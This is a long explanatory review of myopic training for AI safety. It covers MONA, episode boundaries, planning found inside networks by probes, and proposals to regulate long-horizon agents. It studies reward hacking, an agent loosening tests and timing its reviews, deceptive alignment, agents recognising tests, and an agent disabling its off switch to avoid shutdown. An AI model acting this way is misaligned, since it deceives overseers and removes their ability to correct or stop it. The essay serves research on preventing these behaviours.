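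Further tests made the hack harder by requiring two or three boxes to block the camera instead of one. Designers could then allow the agent a longer horizon before it started to hack. This is of limited use because, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, designers won't know in practice how many steps a hack takes. Without any approval, the agent couldn't solve the task unless it had a longer horizon, but it hacked less than an agent with very noisy approval.

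MONA also worked with a neural network and PPO in place of the exact calculation. In one test, training started from a network that always blocked the camera, and MONA removed this habit in about as many steps as it took to learn the task from scratch. This suggests that MONA changes what training reinforces, rather than only keeping the agent from discovering the hack.

### Horizons of more than one step

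Camera Dropbox illustrates M-step myopia, Farquhar and colleagues' name for a compromise between MONA and ordinary training. The agent counts environment rewards over only M steps, and the overseer's approval covers what comes after. Environment rewards beyond that limit have no weight in the agent's objective, whereas ordinary discounting only reduces their weight.

But when M is greater than 1, later rewards can still influence an action indirectly. Suppose an agent takes one step a day and M is 2. Training adjusts Monday's action for the rewards of Monday and Tuesday, and Tuesday's action for the rewards of Tuesday and Wednesday. Wednesday's reward therefore affects what the agent does on Tuesday, which affects which action on Monday brings the most reward over those first two days. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be more benign than optimising Monday's action for Wednesday's reward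 directly, but they find the effects hard to predict.

A longer horizon doesn't guarantee a higher return. In their counterexample, an agent chooses between two paths. Lindner recalled the rewards as roughly 1, −10 and 100 on the first path and −1, 10 and −100 on the second. An agent that counts only one step compares 1 with −1 and takes the first path. An agent that counts two steps compares −9 with 9 and takes the second, for a total reward of −91. An agent that counts all three steps takes the first path again.

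The same kind of accident could lead a short-sighted agent into a hack, if the preparation happened to earn immediate reward for some other reason. Because of this possibility, Farquhar and colleagues could not prove that MONA rules out any particular class of hacks. They consider such accidents unlikely in the real world and much less dangerous than a deliberate search for hacks.

### Why approval must not depend on outcomes

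The loan task shows why it is risky for an overseer to check what an action leads to before approving it, even though this might seem more reliable. Instead of rating the agent's summary directly, the experimenters gave it to a copy of the model that no longer learned. This frozen copy made the loan decision, and the reward for that decision served as approval for the summary. The agent's own later decisions played no part in this approval, but it soon learned to write more negative or more positive summaries depending on the applicant's nationality. The tone affected the frozen copy's decisions, so the multi-step hack returned with the frozen copy carrying out the last step.

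Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to produce approval, which the table lists from roughly the safest to the least safe.

| How the overseer arrives at the approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help if the overseer completed the task itself | Rejects good plans that the overseer could not carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Rejects good plans that the overseer does not understand |
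| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward without revealing that it comes from a hack |
| Completes the task itself in a simulator and looks at the reward | The agent may nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent complete the task in a simulator | Gives nearly the same incentives as ordinary training |
| Lets the agent complete the task for real and scores the result | Is the same as ordinary training |

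The main experiments used the approach in the second row, which the researchers expect to be the right choice in many cases. Training doesn't have to run in real time, so the overseer can still put a lot of effort into a prediction, for instance by commissioning a research team.

Outcomes can also influence training through the overseer's predictions. Filan discusses an older argument by the AI researcher Richard Ngo about an agent that writes a book. The overseer reads the first paragraph, predicts that the finished book will sell well, and approves, without realising that the book will sell because it is clever propaganda. The danger arises when the overseer foresees the success but not how the agent will achieve it. An overseer that foresees nothing is safe because it has no reason to favour the first paragraph, and one that foresees everything is safe because it will object to the propaganda.

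Lindner accepted the logic but thought such overseers unlikely, except perhaps for prediction markets. Filan's other example seems harder to dismiss. An agent might set up a company or a computer program that pursues a stated target. The overseer can reasonably predict that the target will be met, but not how, and would then reward the agent for a result it never examined. Lindner called this the key problem in choosing an approval signal and said the team had no general answer.

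### How much work counts as one step

MONA limits the optimisation horizon to one step, so the protection depends on what a step contains. Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending with either a reward or a response from the environment that the policy could take into account. They suspect that a long series of steps is harder to evaluate than a single step of similar length, because the agent can react to what happens along the way. They add that very long or very consequential single steps are also hard to evaluate.

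By this definition, a single step can be long. In the language-model experiments, the model could write up to 4,096 tokens in one step, and the whole text shared one reward. If each token counts as a time step, a one-step horizon covered up to 4,096 time steps. A step in MONA is therefore closer to an option or an action chunk than to a time step. As in per-decision discounting with γd at 0, the agent still optimises over the whole of the current unit.

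Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to keep each step safely shorter than the agent would need to do unacceptable damage. A turn of dialogue or a single web request is a natural size. The limit might be loose for a weak agent but very tight for one far more capable than humans, and nobody knows how tight. Lindner, with a different emphasis, told Filan he would choose the longest step in which the model can neither cause a catastrophe nor set up a plan from which people couldn't recover, because longer steps allow better strategies. An agent that might otherwise work for a day before anyone judged the result could work for an hour. Designers would need to study how quickly a model could do harm and measure how accurately their overseers judge work of different lengths.

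Very small steps have drawbacks too. One reply below the blog post suggests that if an agent's basic actions are as small as clicking a button, a step should contain perhaps 100 of them. To avoid simple mistakes, it also recommends showing the overseer the immediate result of each step, which slightly relaxes the rule against using observed outcomes.

The rest of this discussion is inference. Suppose an agent maintains a shop's payment software and can edit both the program and the tests that check it. If the overseer judges every edit, an edit that loosens the check on rounding errors has to look sensible by itself, and a careful overseer will probably mark it down. If the overseer judges one finished file at a time, it still judges the loosened check separately from the program, but the agent can now hide that edit among 40 harmless changes.

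If the overseer gives one score at the end of a week, the loosened check from Monday and the clean test report from Friday share that score. Training then rewards Monday's edit for the good impression that Friday's report made, which is the kind of link MONA is supposed to cut. This happens even though the algorithm and the stated horizon of one step have not changed.

The agent would probably also run the tests during the week and read the results. Each result is a response from the environment, so under the paper's definition the week contains many steps, and scoring them jointly is ordinary reinforcement learning with a horizon of a week. Lindner's hour of work would also contain many such responses. Because the number of "steps" could be misleading, an inspector who wants to know the training horizon should ask how much working time can pass between an action and the last reward credited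 to it.

### When the agent decides that a step is over

Many agents decide when to hand in their work. If handing it in also ends the step, the agent influences its own optimisation horizon. Suppose the payment agent can ask for a review whenever it likes. A single honest edit gets an average approval of 0.6. If the agent waits until the faulty program passes the loosened check, the overseer sees a finished feature that passes all its tests and gives it 0.9. Training will make the agent more likely to wait, even though no reward from a later step counts.

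The agent wouldn't benefit from more frequent reviews, because each action gets credit only for the current step's reward, so ten reviews at 0.6 are no better for it than one. Step length would therefore drift towards whatever earns the highest score per review. If overseers give more approval for more visible progress, steps will often get longer.

In the language-model experiments, the model could stop writing at any point up to a limit of 4,096 tokens. A designer could end any agent's step at a similar limit, set in time steps or in hours. Unlike a time limit on ordinary options, this one also limits the optimisation horizon, because the step gets no credit for what happens after it ends. The agent can continue its plan in the next step, but training doesn't reward it for having prepared the plan. This holds only if the overseer judges each step without waiting for the next.

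### What the method gives up

MONA does not prevent hacks that fit inside one step. In the test-writing experiment, the model sometimes wrote code that recognised each expected test and returned the stored answer. The penalty for long code, which is separate from MONA, removed the benefit of doing this. The chatbot that flatters its users would earn just as much reward under MONA. Farquhar and colleagues therefore see the method as a supplement to better oversight of single steps.

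The agent will also earn less of the specified reward than an ordinary agent, almost by definition, because it doesn't maximise the total. If the reward is accurate, this is a real loss. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought the move was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. An agent that depended on human approval would have struggled to learn it.

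Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks the example exaggerates how much MONA would limit performance. Lee Sedol and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it, even though they didn't fully understand it. Some opening moves that computers discovered look bad to people at first, but often stop looking bad once people look about ten moves ahead, in a game of around 200. Filan suggests training a Go program with approval from a player at the level of a strong amateur and measuring how far it surpasses that player. Lindner liked the idea, and he also expects MONA to allow better-than-human performance in research, because he can often recognise a good proposal that he wouldn't have come up with himself.

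In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for existing systems, because developers could still find and correct most hacks by monitoring. They expect monitoring to become less reliable when it is part of training. For example, an agent trained to make money might discover that it can send people ransomware. A scanner that checks outgoing code would catch this at first. But an ordinary agent that loses reward whenever the scanner flags its code might learn to compress the code until the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compressing the code would earn no extra approval, even if the overseer had never thought of it.

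Finally, MONA removes an incentive for long-term aims but does not guarantee that the agent has none. The agent may have acquired aims in earlier training that differ from its reward. The blog post by Farquhar and colleagues describes an agent that thinks about its own situation during a task and chooses an action that commits its future selves to a course it prefers. MONA doesn't reward such reasoning, but an agent might still do it, since myopic training may not lead to myopic thinking.

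### A later test with learned approval

The approval in Camera Dropbox came from a policy that already solved the task perfectly. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested what happens when a program has to learn the approval from examples. Heath is an independent researcher, and his preprint has not been peer-reviewed.

Heath first checked the original result against data that the DeepMind team had released. Ordinary PPO training ended with the agent hacking in 91.5 per cent of cases and behaving as intended in 7.7 per cent. With MONA, the figures were 0.0 and 99.9 per cent. These figures come from the released data rather than a new training run, but he did rerun the version that calculates values exactly.

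For the learned approval, he trained one simple classifier to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it would lead to a hack. The approval was the first probability minus the second. The best agent with this approval never hacked, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9 per cent of cases.

That agent trained for 1,536 time steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most settings only once. He attributes the poor performance to too little training and warns that an agent that fails at almost everything has no opportunity to hack. Longer training might make the agent competent and honest, or it might bring the hack back.

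Even a good result would leave MONA's central claim untested, because one of the classifiers had learned from examples of the hack. Farquhar and colleagues intend the method for overseers who wouldn't recognise a hack. A more direct test would train the approval only on judgements of whether each action looks useful, then check whether the agent learns to block the camera.

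## Short training horizons and planning inside the network

MONA determines which rewards count in training, and its incentive theorem covers only what an agent could gain by controlling later events. Neither determines what the trained network computes. Training selects for behaviour without specifying how the network produces it, so a network trained with a one-step horizon could still represent distant events and act on them.

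### The button environment

The forum post *Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition. An agent with myopic cognition gives no weight to later outcomes when it chooses. Myopic training may produce such an agent, but according to the post, it isn't sufficient, and it is still unclear exactly what myopic cognition is.

The post uses a button to illustrate the problem. In each episode, an agent can press it or refrain. Pressing adds 1 to the reward in the current episode and subtracts 10 from the reward in the next. An agent that maximizes total reward refrains, because every press lowers the total by 9. An agent that maximizes only the current episode's reward always presses, and from the second episode on it gets 1 − 10 = −9 per episode.

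For safety, a designer would like an agent to press the button every time, even though its total score is then very poor. An agent that refrains gives up reward now for more reward later. Deceptive alignment has the same structure, because an agent with unwanted aims behaves well during training so that it can pursue those aims later.

### Why a myopic agent might still refrain

An agent that cares only about the current episode can still have reasons not to press. Suppose the agents in all episodes reason alike and know it. If an agent presses, it can infer that its predecessor probably pressed too, which leaves it with −9. If it refrains, it can infer that its predecessor refrained, which leaves it with 0, so refraining looks better. This reasoning is called superrationality.

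Uncertainty about the time can have the same effect. In another version, pressing makes every agent lose 10 after time step 1,000. An agent that doesn't know the time step expects to lose more than it gains by pressing if it thinks the chance that step 1,000 has passed is above 10 per cent. Similarly, an agent that can't tell whether it is still in training might behave deceptively in case it is.

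The post also describes an environment with two buttons. "Stop" ends the environment and gives the current agent a reward of 1. "Deference" gives the current agent -1 and the previous one 10. The current agent may be a simulation that its predecessor is running to decide whether to let it exist. In that case, pressing "deference" improves its chances of existing, whereas an agent that already exists seems to lose nothing by pressing "stop". By the same logic, a deployed model might defer to the aims of its earlier versions.

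Finally, an agent may have an unwanted goal that is myopic, such as "do not press the button". Every sequence of actions fits some myopic goal, so knowing that an agent is myopic never proves that it is safe. According to the post, such goals are unlikely to matter in practice.

All but the last of these cases require an agent that reasons about copies of itself, simulations or its own place in time. The post suggests designing agents with a "dumb decision theory" that ignores such considerations. A later commenter thinks common reinforcement learning methods already train agents to act this way in the prisoner's dilemma and similar situations, if those situations occur in training. The commenter still worries about agents that are unsure of their situation, and expects long-term values to prevail in agents that reason at length.

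### Where an episode ends

The button environment assumes that episode boundaries are known. Carlsmith's *Two concepts of an "episode"* explains why designers may be wrong about where those boundaries are. The intuitive episode is whatever unit seems natural to the designers, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The incentivised episode is the period over which training punishes a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. If training runs from January to July, the incentivised episode can't exceed six months, because no update could have depended on anything after training ended. It may be far shorter.

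A designer can test whether an agent's planning horizon matches its training horizon by letting it give up reward in one episode to increase reward in the next. Suppose that each episode is a day, and that each day the agent can take a reward of 1 for itself or give 10 to the next day's agent. If training reinforces actions only for reward received the same day, the agent should learn to take the 1. Carlsmith reports that Krueger and colleagues tried this in 2020 with simple agents. Agents trained with a basic policy-gradient method, which directly adjusts the probabilities of actions, kept the reward for themselves. But two of five Q-learning agents learned to give almost 90 per cent of the time, although the algorithm ignored all rewards from later days.

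Carlsmith's explanation is that Q-learning averages the rewards that have followed each action. An agent that usually gives also usually receives 10 for having given the day before, and this 10 is counted in the average for giving. Taking the 1 brings a total of 11 after a day of giving but only 1 after a day of taking, so the average for taking need not exceed the average for giving. A designer who had set the discount factor to 0 and treated each day as an episode would have been wrong about what training encouraged.

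The mismatch also affects language models. Carlsmith points out that training a transformer to predict the next token also rewards computation at one token that helps to predict later ones. Next-token prediction is therefore not fully myopic, even though the model outputs one token at a time and a designer might treat each token as an episode.

### Do longer episodes lead to goals beyond them?

Carlsmith gives the example of a model trained to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. It could learn the goal of getting coins within those ten minutes, or of getting coins over all time. Both goals may earn the same reward, because the training ignores what happens after ten minutes. The training penalises the longer-term goal only if the model gives up coins within the ten minutes to pursue it.

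Later in the same work, Carlsmith asks whether longer episodes make such goals more likely. Training applies no direct pressure to care about what happens after an episode, whether the episode lasts five minutes or a month. Still, he thinks longer episodes raise the probability somewhat. A model trained on month-long episodes gets practice in reasoning about distant consequences and learns to predict them better, and it could use those skills to pursue a goal with no end date. He also has an intuition that a model used to caring about a month would more readily extend its concern indefinitely, but he calls this intuition very hazy and doesn't know how to justify it.

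Long episodes are a problem even if the model's goals don't extend past the end of the episode. A model whose goal is reward over the next month has reason to help seize control of the reward process if doing so would increase that reward within the month.

Designers may also use short episodes to create long-term goals on purpose. Nobody can train a model on thousands of year-long attempts to run a company, so a designer might reward each action by how much it seems likely to raise next year's profit. If this works, the model will have a goal that extends far beyond its episode. Carlsmith worries that such judgements are noisier than real results. An evaluator may see that a plan will make the company successful but miss that it will harm other people, and so might reward a dangerous long-term goal along with the intended one.

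MONA's approval resembles this arrangement, though this is an inference. A network could learn to score well by predicting the overseer's opinion or by pursuing the distant result the overseer has in mind. The optimisation horizon would be the same either way.

### Can a myopic model safely imitate a far-sighted one?

In *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (2021), Evan Hubinger proposes using this gap between what a model aims for and what it reasons about. His example is a model that imitates HCH, an idealised process in which a person answers questions with help from copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. HCH would be far too slow to run, but a model might learn to predict its answers.

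Hubinger's model would aim only to make its own output match what HCH would do. To do that, it might need to think about events years away. But achieving its goal wouldn't depend on whether those events happened, so it would have no reason to influence them by misleading its trainers now. Similarly, someone paid to predict a grandmaster's next chess move must think many moves ahead but doesn't mind who wins.

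The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that this moves the danger without removing it. If the model has to design a system of tiny machines that works correctly for days, then in his view producing that design is far-sighted work, whatever the parts that do it look like. He endorsed a summary by a commenter called TekhneMakre, who wrote that if a plan succeeds in bringing about chosen distant consequences, whatever produced the plan must have reasoned about them.

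Another commenter, dxu, trying to represent Yudkowsky's view, argued that a model will be too weak to be useful unless it captures the far-sighted part of what it imitates. But then, dxu argued, it will also capture any deception the original would use, because deception comes from the same kind of reasoning as useful planning.

Hubinger answered that the designers should choose an imitation target that wouldn't deceive anyone. Imitation is meant to get the results of a safe process with a practical amount of resources. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could build a sufficiently faithful copy in time, and expected imperfect copies to become lethal when scaled up to do vast amounts of work.

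Hubinger cites a decision rule called LCDT as evidence that such a model is possible in principle. An agent following LCDT assumes that its actions can't influence other agents' decisions, so it sees no benefit in deceiving anyone. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* applies the rule to simple problems, such as imitating a human. One problem also lets the agent rewrite its own algorithm, because an agent that removed its own myopia would be of little use. Hubinger doesn't expect the final solution to look much like LCDT, since the rule needs a definition of "agent". Another commenter, Joe Collman, thought the rule would remove the bad incentives but leave the agent too broken to do anything useful.

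Richard Ngo asked Hubinger why a model trained to imitate HCH wouldn't adopt HCH's long-term goals. Hubinger agreed that training on imitation alone would most likely produce a model with the wrong goal. But he claims that a safe myopic imitator could exist and is simple enough to aim for. Other steps in his plan are meant to produce one.

Both sides accept that a useful imitator must reason about distant consequences. So even if Hubinger is right, a myopic goal would change the purpose of the model's internal planning but not shorten it. An inspector who found a long plan inside the network couldn't tell from the plan alone whether the model's goal was myopic.

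*My path to prosaic alignment and open questions* (2023) takes a more optimistic view of training itself, arguing that the myopic pretraining of language models doesn't appear to create optimisers with their own goals inside the network. But a network can plan without having such goals, and researchers have since examined several networks directly and found plans inside them.

### Plans inside a network that plays Sokoban

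Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so a single wrong push may make the level unsolvable. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) examines a small network that learned the game by trial and error. It has no built-in planner and outputs one move at a time. The reward is −0.1 for each move, 1 for each box on a target, and 10 for finishing the level.

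The researchers looked for plans by training probes, simple formulas that predict a fact from a network's activations (the numbers it computes as it runs). One probe predicted which way a box would next move off each square. It correctly predicted over 90 per cent of box moves 50 time steps before they happened.

A probe can find information that the network never uses. The researchers therefore changed the activations just enough to make the probe predict a different direction, then checked whether the game changed to match. The table shows the results for four probes. The F1 score, which is at most 100, combines the share of a probe's predictions that are correct with the share of real events it finds.

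| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Changes that altered the game as intended, on average | The same, in the best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the player | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The average for boxes is only about half because many of the changes would have made the level unsolvable, for instance by pushing a box against a wall from which it could never reach its target, and the network often did not follow those changes. In the best-case test, the researchers tried all three other directions and counted a success if any of them worked without getting a box stuck in this way. The probe for the player's direction predicted well but had little effect, so an inspector who relied on prediction alone would have overrated its importance.

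When the researchers forced a poor plan on the network and then stopped intervening, it usually formed a better plan and followed that. If an overseer deletes an unwanted step once, the network might therefore form a new plan that leads to the same result.

The network also planned better when it had more time to compute. When the researchers showed it the opening position for six extra rounds without carrying out its moves, its success rate rose by 4.7 per cent. In levels that it solved only with the extra rounds, it had pushed the first box onto a target about four time steps too early without them.

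The network had even learned to give itself more time to plan. Early in a level, the player sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although each move carried a penalty of 0.1. During these seemingly aimless walks, the network was working out its next 50 moves. At the start of such a circle, the F1 score of the box probe was 51, compared with 68 at similar points elsewhere, and the plan then improved about 60 per cent faster per time step than usual. Giving the network six extra rounds of computation at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles.

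In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) also found plans in the same type of network and showed that altering them changed its behaviour. The two studies shared an author and used similar probes, so they aren't fully independent evidence. Bush and colleagues found that the plans emerged during training at the same time as the ability to benefit from extra computation. They think the process strongly resembles a parallel search from both ends of the problem. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network compares the values of competing plans, but they have low confidence in this result. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2026) later located the plans more precisely. Particular channels of the network's memory each stand for one direction, and a high activation at a square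 means that a box there will move in that direction.

A network that plans internally has no separate planner whose search depth could be capped. But the Sokoban results don't show what a short training horizon would do, because training counted rewards from much later in the level. Models trained to predict only the next token or action are a closer test, though Carlsmith's reservation about transformers applies.

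### How far ahead language models plan

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. Before writing the second line of a couplet, it represents a word that could end that line. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) describes the result as a plan that moves to the line break and looks for similar behaviour in three families of open models with up to 70 billion parameters.

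*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for calling something a plan. The model must have an internal representation that causes it to produce a particular later word or idea, and that representation must shape the text leading up to it. For example, a model planning to write "accountant" has to write "an" before it instead of "a". In Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, planning ability increased with size. When completing rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

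Other work suggests that the internal horizon is short. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) tested language models on simple problems of finding a path through a network of points in a single forward pass, without writing out any reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, given a few examples, managed paths of at most seven steps. Larger models improved much more at handling extra branches at each point than at handling longer paths. A different model or task might give another limit, and the study could not fine-tune the most capable models.

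Most current models write out their reasoning before they answer. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) trained probes to test whether a model's hidden states contain a plan for the whole chain of reasoning before the model starts writing it. It found that the hidden states mainly support the next local step, although some earlier studies had predicted later steps from early hidden states with good accuracy.

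A model with a short internal horizon can still make long plans by writing down an intermediate result and continuing from there. The short horizon may still help an overseer, because a model that can hold only a few steps in its hidden states has to write out longer plans in text that a person or a monitor can read. This is an inference, and it assumes that the text reflects the model's actual reasoning.

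Researchers are already working to extend planning that produces no text. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) trains models to run their hidden states several steps forward before they output a visible token, which improved their results on Sudoku and other structured planning tasks. The paper proposes letting models learn where to pause for these hidden thoughts, with an adaptive cap on their length. Unlike the planning in the Sokoban network, this planning happens in countable extra steps, which a designer could limit.

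### Hidden units that last many time steps

A network can also group its actions in time internally while it outputs them one by one. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues trained networks to predict the next action of expert agents that visited coloured squares in a certain order. In one environment, the agent moved on a 7 × 7 grid. In the other, it controlled eight joints of a simulated four-legged robot called the ant. The training data did not include rewards or labels showing which colour the expert was heading for.

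In the grid world, the network was trained to predict only one time step ahead, but a linear probe could still decode from its activations which subgoal the expert was pursuing. The probe's predictions became more certain as the expert moved. Representing the destination helped the network because the expert's next action depends on where it is going. This fits the premise, which Hubinger and his critics share, that imitating a far-sighted agent requires some of its foresight, but it doesn't show that the network had goals of its own.

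Kobayashi and colleagues then froze the network and added a second one, the metacontroller, which steers the first by changing its activations halfway through. At each time step, the metacontroller proposes a new code z̃ for the behaviour it wants. A gate β between 0 and 1 decides how much of the proposal replaces the code already in force:

z_t = β_t z̃_t + (1 − β_t) z_(t−1)

If the current code is 0.2 and the proposal is 1.0, a gate of 0.05 moves the code only to 0.24, so the behaviour continues almost unchanged. A gate of 1 replaces the code and starts a new behaviour. The gate therefore acts as an option's termination function, and the time between two switches is the duration of a hidden option.

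The metacontroller learns when to switch by minimising both the error in predicting the expert's next action and a penalty on the information in the proposed codes. The penalty discourages it from repeatedly specifying new behaviours. During training, the metacontroller is given the whole recording, including what the expert does later.

The gate settled close to 0 or 1 and switched when the expert changed subgoals. It did this without an explicit penalty for switching, such as a deliberation cost. But the frozen network was essential. When Kobayashi and colleagues trained both networks together, most settings produced a single switch at the beginning, so one hidden option covered the whole sequence. Option-critic sometimes fails in the same way.

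Next, the agent had to earn rewards on tasks longer than any in its training. On the grid, it had trained on sequences of six colours and had to visit twelve, with a single reward at the end. Random sampling from the original network succeeded about once in a million attempts, too rarely for ordinary reinforcement learning to improve the network. Kobayashi and colleagues instead trained a policy to choose the hidden codes, without access to the future, and left the gate's parameters fixed. This agent reached a high success rate, while none of the alternatives learned the task within a million episodes. One alternative, whose gate had to switch at every time step, started with a fairly high success rate, but training couldn't identify which of its many choices had led to the reward.

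This failure contrasts with the grid-world experiment by Liu and Jing, in which forcing options to end after every time step did little harm. The agent in that experiment received enough rewards to learn without long options. Making the agent choose afresh at every time step would probably do much more harm when the only reward comes after twelve colours.

The ant's joints receive a new command at every time step, whether a hidden option lasts for one step or hundreds, so an observer who sees only the joint movements might think the agent makes a fresh decision each time. To count its actual decisions, the observer would need to record the gate. The rule for switching stays fixed while the agent learns from reward, so durations can't drift as they do in option-critic, but they still vary with the distance to the next subgoal. The gate's equation sets no maximum duration, so an option could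 last until the episode ends, which happens after at most 100 time steps on the grid and 500 for the ant.

A designer could limit how long each code lasts by forcing the gate open after a fixed number of time steps, though the policy could then choose the same code again, just as an agent can restart an option after a time limit. Kobayashi and colleagues hope that metacontrollers will make large models easier to interpret and steer, but have tested the method only in these two environments. An ordinary language model has no such gate, so an inspector would first have to find any similar units with probes, and would need some idea of which subgoals to look for.

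## Proposals to regulate agents by how far they plan or act

Regulators could not easily search every agent for hidden plans, so two proposals would regulate agents by how far they plan or act. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes stopping developers from building highly capable agents that plan for the long term. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take before a person steps in.

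### A ban on capable long-term planners

Michael Cohen and his co-authors define a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer whichever plan it expects to better serve a given goal over a long time horizon. Cohen said on the Center for AI Policy's podcast in 2024 that reinforcement learning agents with long horizons are the central example.

The argument for a ban is that people can withhold an agent's reward, which gives the agent a reason to take control away from them. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for each day it keeps running, and each day there is a 1 per cent chance that its owners shut it down for good. It could cut that chance to 0.1 per cent by disabling the off switch. If it counts only today's reward, disabling the switch raises its expected reward from 0.99 to 0.999. If it counts all future rewards equally, the expected total rises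 from 99 to 999. An agent with the longer horizon would disable the switch even if it had to lose a month's reward to do so.

In a summary for the Center for AI Policy, Cohen argued that advanced reinforcement learning agents will probably be very good at maximising reward, and that maximising expected reward requires removing threats to it. The chance of interruption never falls to zero, so the agent always has a reason to use more resources to reduce it. The argument also assumes that the agent understands the world at least as well as people do, is willing to consider that interfering with the source of its reward might be worthwhile, and has some way to take over.

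The first step is open to doubt, because training doesn't always produce an agent that pursues its reward. Cohen himself regarded the language models of 2024 as weak reinforcement learners whose strength came from imitating human text. He also thinks some long-term planning agents would be harmless or even "magnificent", but that nobody yet knows how to build them.

Cohen has proposed a safer design, which he calls Boxed Myopic AI. The agent works with a person in a sealed room, and its episode ends when the person presses the button that opens the door. Nothing that happens outside can affect its reward, so it has no reason to influence the outside world. The optimisation horizon has a hard limit, but that limit depends on when the person opens the door. If the person stayed for a month, the agent could plan for a month, but only for events in the room. Cohen acknowledges that such an agent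 would be inconvenient for work that needs frequent contact with the economy.

### Why tests might not reveal the danger

Cohen and colleagues think that tests are unlikely to expose dangerous tendencies in sufficiently capable agents. According to CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from the Berkeley research centre where Cohen was a fellow, testers could learn whether an agent would escape human control only by giving it an opportunity to escape, and it might succeed.

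Testers could instead put the agent in a simulation that it mistakes for the real world. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that this would work only until an agent recognised the test. That agent would behave well because people would deploy it only if it passed. Researchers might publish hundreds of successful results over several years, but none would apply to the first agent that could tell the simulation from reality.

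This is an argument against relying on good behaviour as proof of safety. Tests can still catch agents that fail to recognise them.

### How a regulator would identify such an agent

Cohen suggested to the Center for AI Policy that regulators list the capabilities an agent would need to escape human control, then estimate what computing resources and training methods could produce them. Agents trained with less computation would be exempt. He was unsure where to set the threshold, and mentioned both 10 to the power of "20 something" operations and 10 to the power of "30 something". He would also exempt systems that purely imitate people, because he doesn't expect them to pursue radically superhuman projects. The ban would cover some harmless agents, and he doubts anyone can draw the boundary tightly.

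A developer could not avoid the definition by having an agent learn longer options, because the definition refers to the period over which a plan serves a goal. A five-year plan is equally long-term whether the agent carries it out in ten decisions or ten million. But the definition gives no number for "long". It also depends on what the designers built the algorithm to do, so it might miss an agent that learns to plan without being given a planner, as the Sokoban network did. It might also miss an agent trained with MONA, which can work towards distant goals although its own training counts only one step.

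The computation threshold has a different weakness, because it doesn't measure planning. Osogami describes a common estimate of training computation, 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, which gives about 4 × 10²⁵ operations. The formula doesn't depend on the discount factor or the length of an episode.

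Osogami also points out that an agent can gain much of its planning ability after training, by searching through possible actions before it chooses one. A limit on training computation would miss this added ability. He doesn't think limiting computation during use would solve the problem either, because an agent can store results for later, share the work with other agents, or train itself to do in one step what used to require a long search.

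### Allowing one more action at a time

Osogami proposes limiting what agents do. Designers can leave obviously dangerous actions, such as launching a nuclear weapon, out of the set of actions available to an agent (its action space). Each remaining action should be harmless by itself in normal circumstances. A few such actions together probably carry little risk, but nobody can be sure that thousands or millions of them, chosen to achieve a goal, are safe.

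Osogami's basic rule is that an agent may take T actions in a row once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry a very low existential risk. The rule doesn't require observing the full state of the world, which he considers impossible outside simple environments. The agent's actions are much easier to record.

The formal version starts with an unknown function g₀, which measures the risk of an action sequence z. The sequence is acceptable if g₀(z) is at most 0. A distance d measures how much two sequences differ, and Osogami assumes that their risks differ by no more than this distance. A sequence is strongly acceptable if every sequence within a distance ε of it is acceptable. If Z₀ is the set of sequences that people already know to be strongly acceptable, the regulator can allow every z for which

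min d(z, z₀) ≤ ε

where the minimum is over all z₀ in Z₀. The regulator therefore has to choose Z₀, d and ε. In Osogami's example, Z₀ contains all sequences of up to 1,000 actions, d is the difference in length, and ε is 1. The agent may then take 1,001 actions. If these longer sequences prove safe over a period of use, they join Z₀ and the limit rises to 1,002.

The choice of distance determines how fast the limit rises. If each extra action required one day of evidence, raising the limit from 1,000 to 10,000 actions would take almost 25 years. When Osogami applies the same formula to training computation, he measures distance on a logarithmic scale, so evidence about models trained with 10²⁴ operations would justify training with 10²⁵. A regulator who used that scale for action sequences could raise the limit from 1,000 to 10,000 actions in one step.

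Measuring distance by length alone also makes the assumption about risk implausible. The distance between any two sequences of 1,000 actions is 0, so the assumption implies that they are equally risky, even if one consists of web searches and the other of bank transfers. Osogami acknowledges that length isn't a direct measure of risk, but argues that longer sequences let an agent achieve more and so increase the number of dangerous things it could do. He mentions a finer measure called dynamic time warping, which treats two sequences as similar if they contain the same actions at different speeds, but thinks length would be easier for regulators to apply widely.

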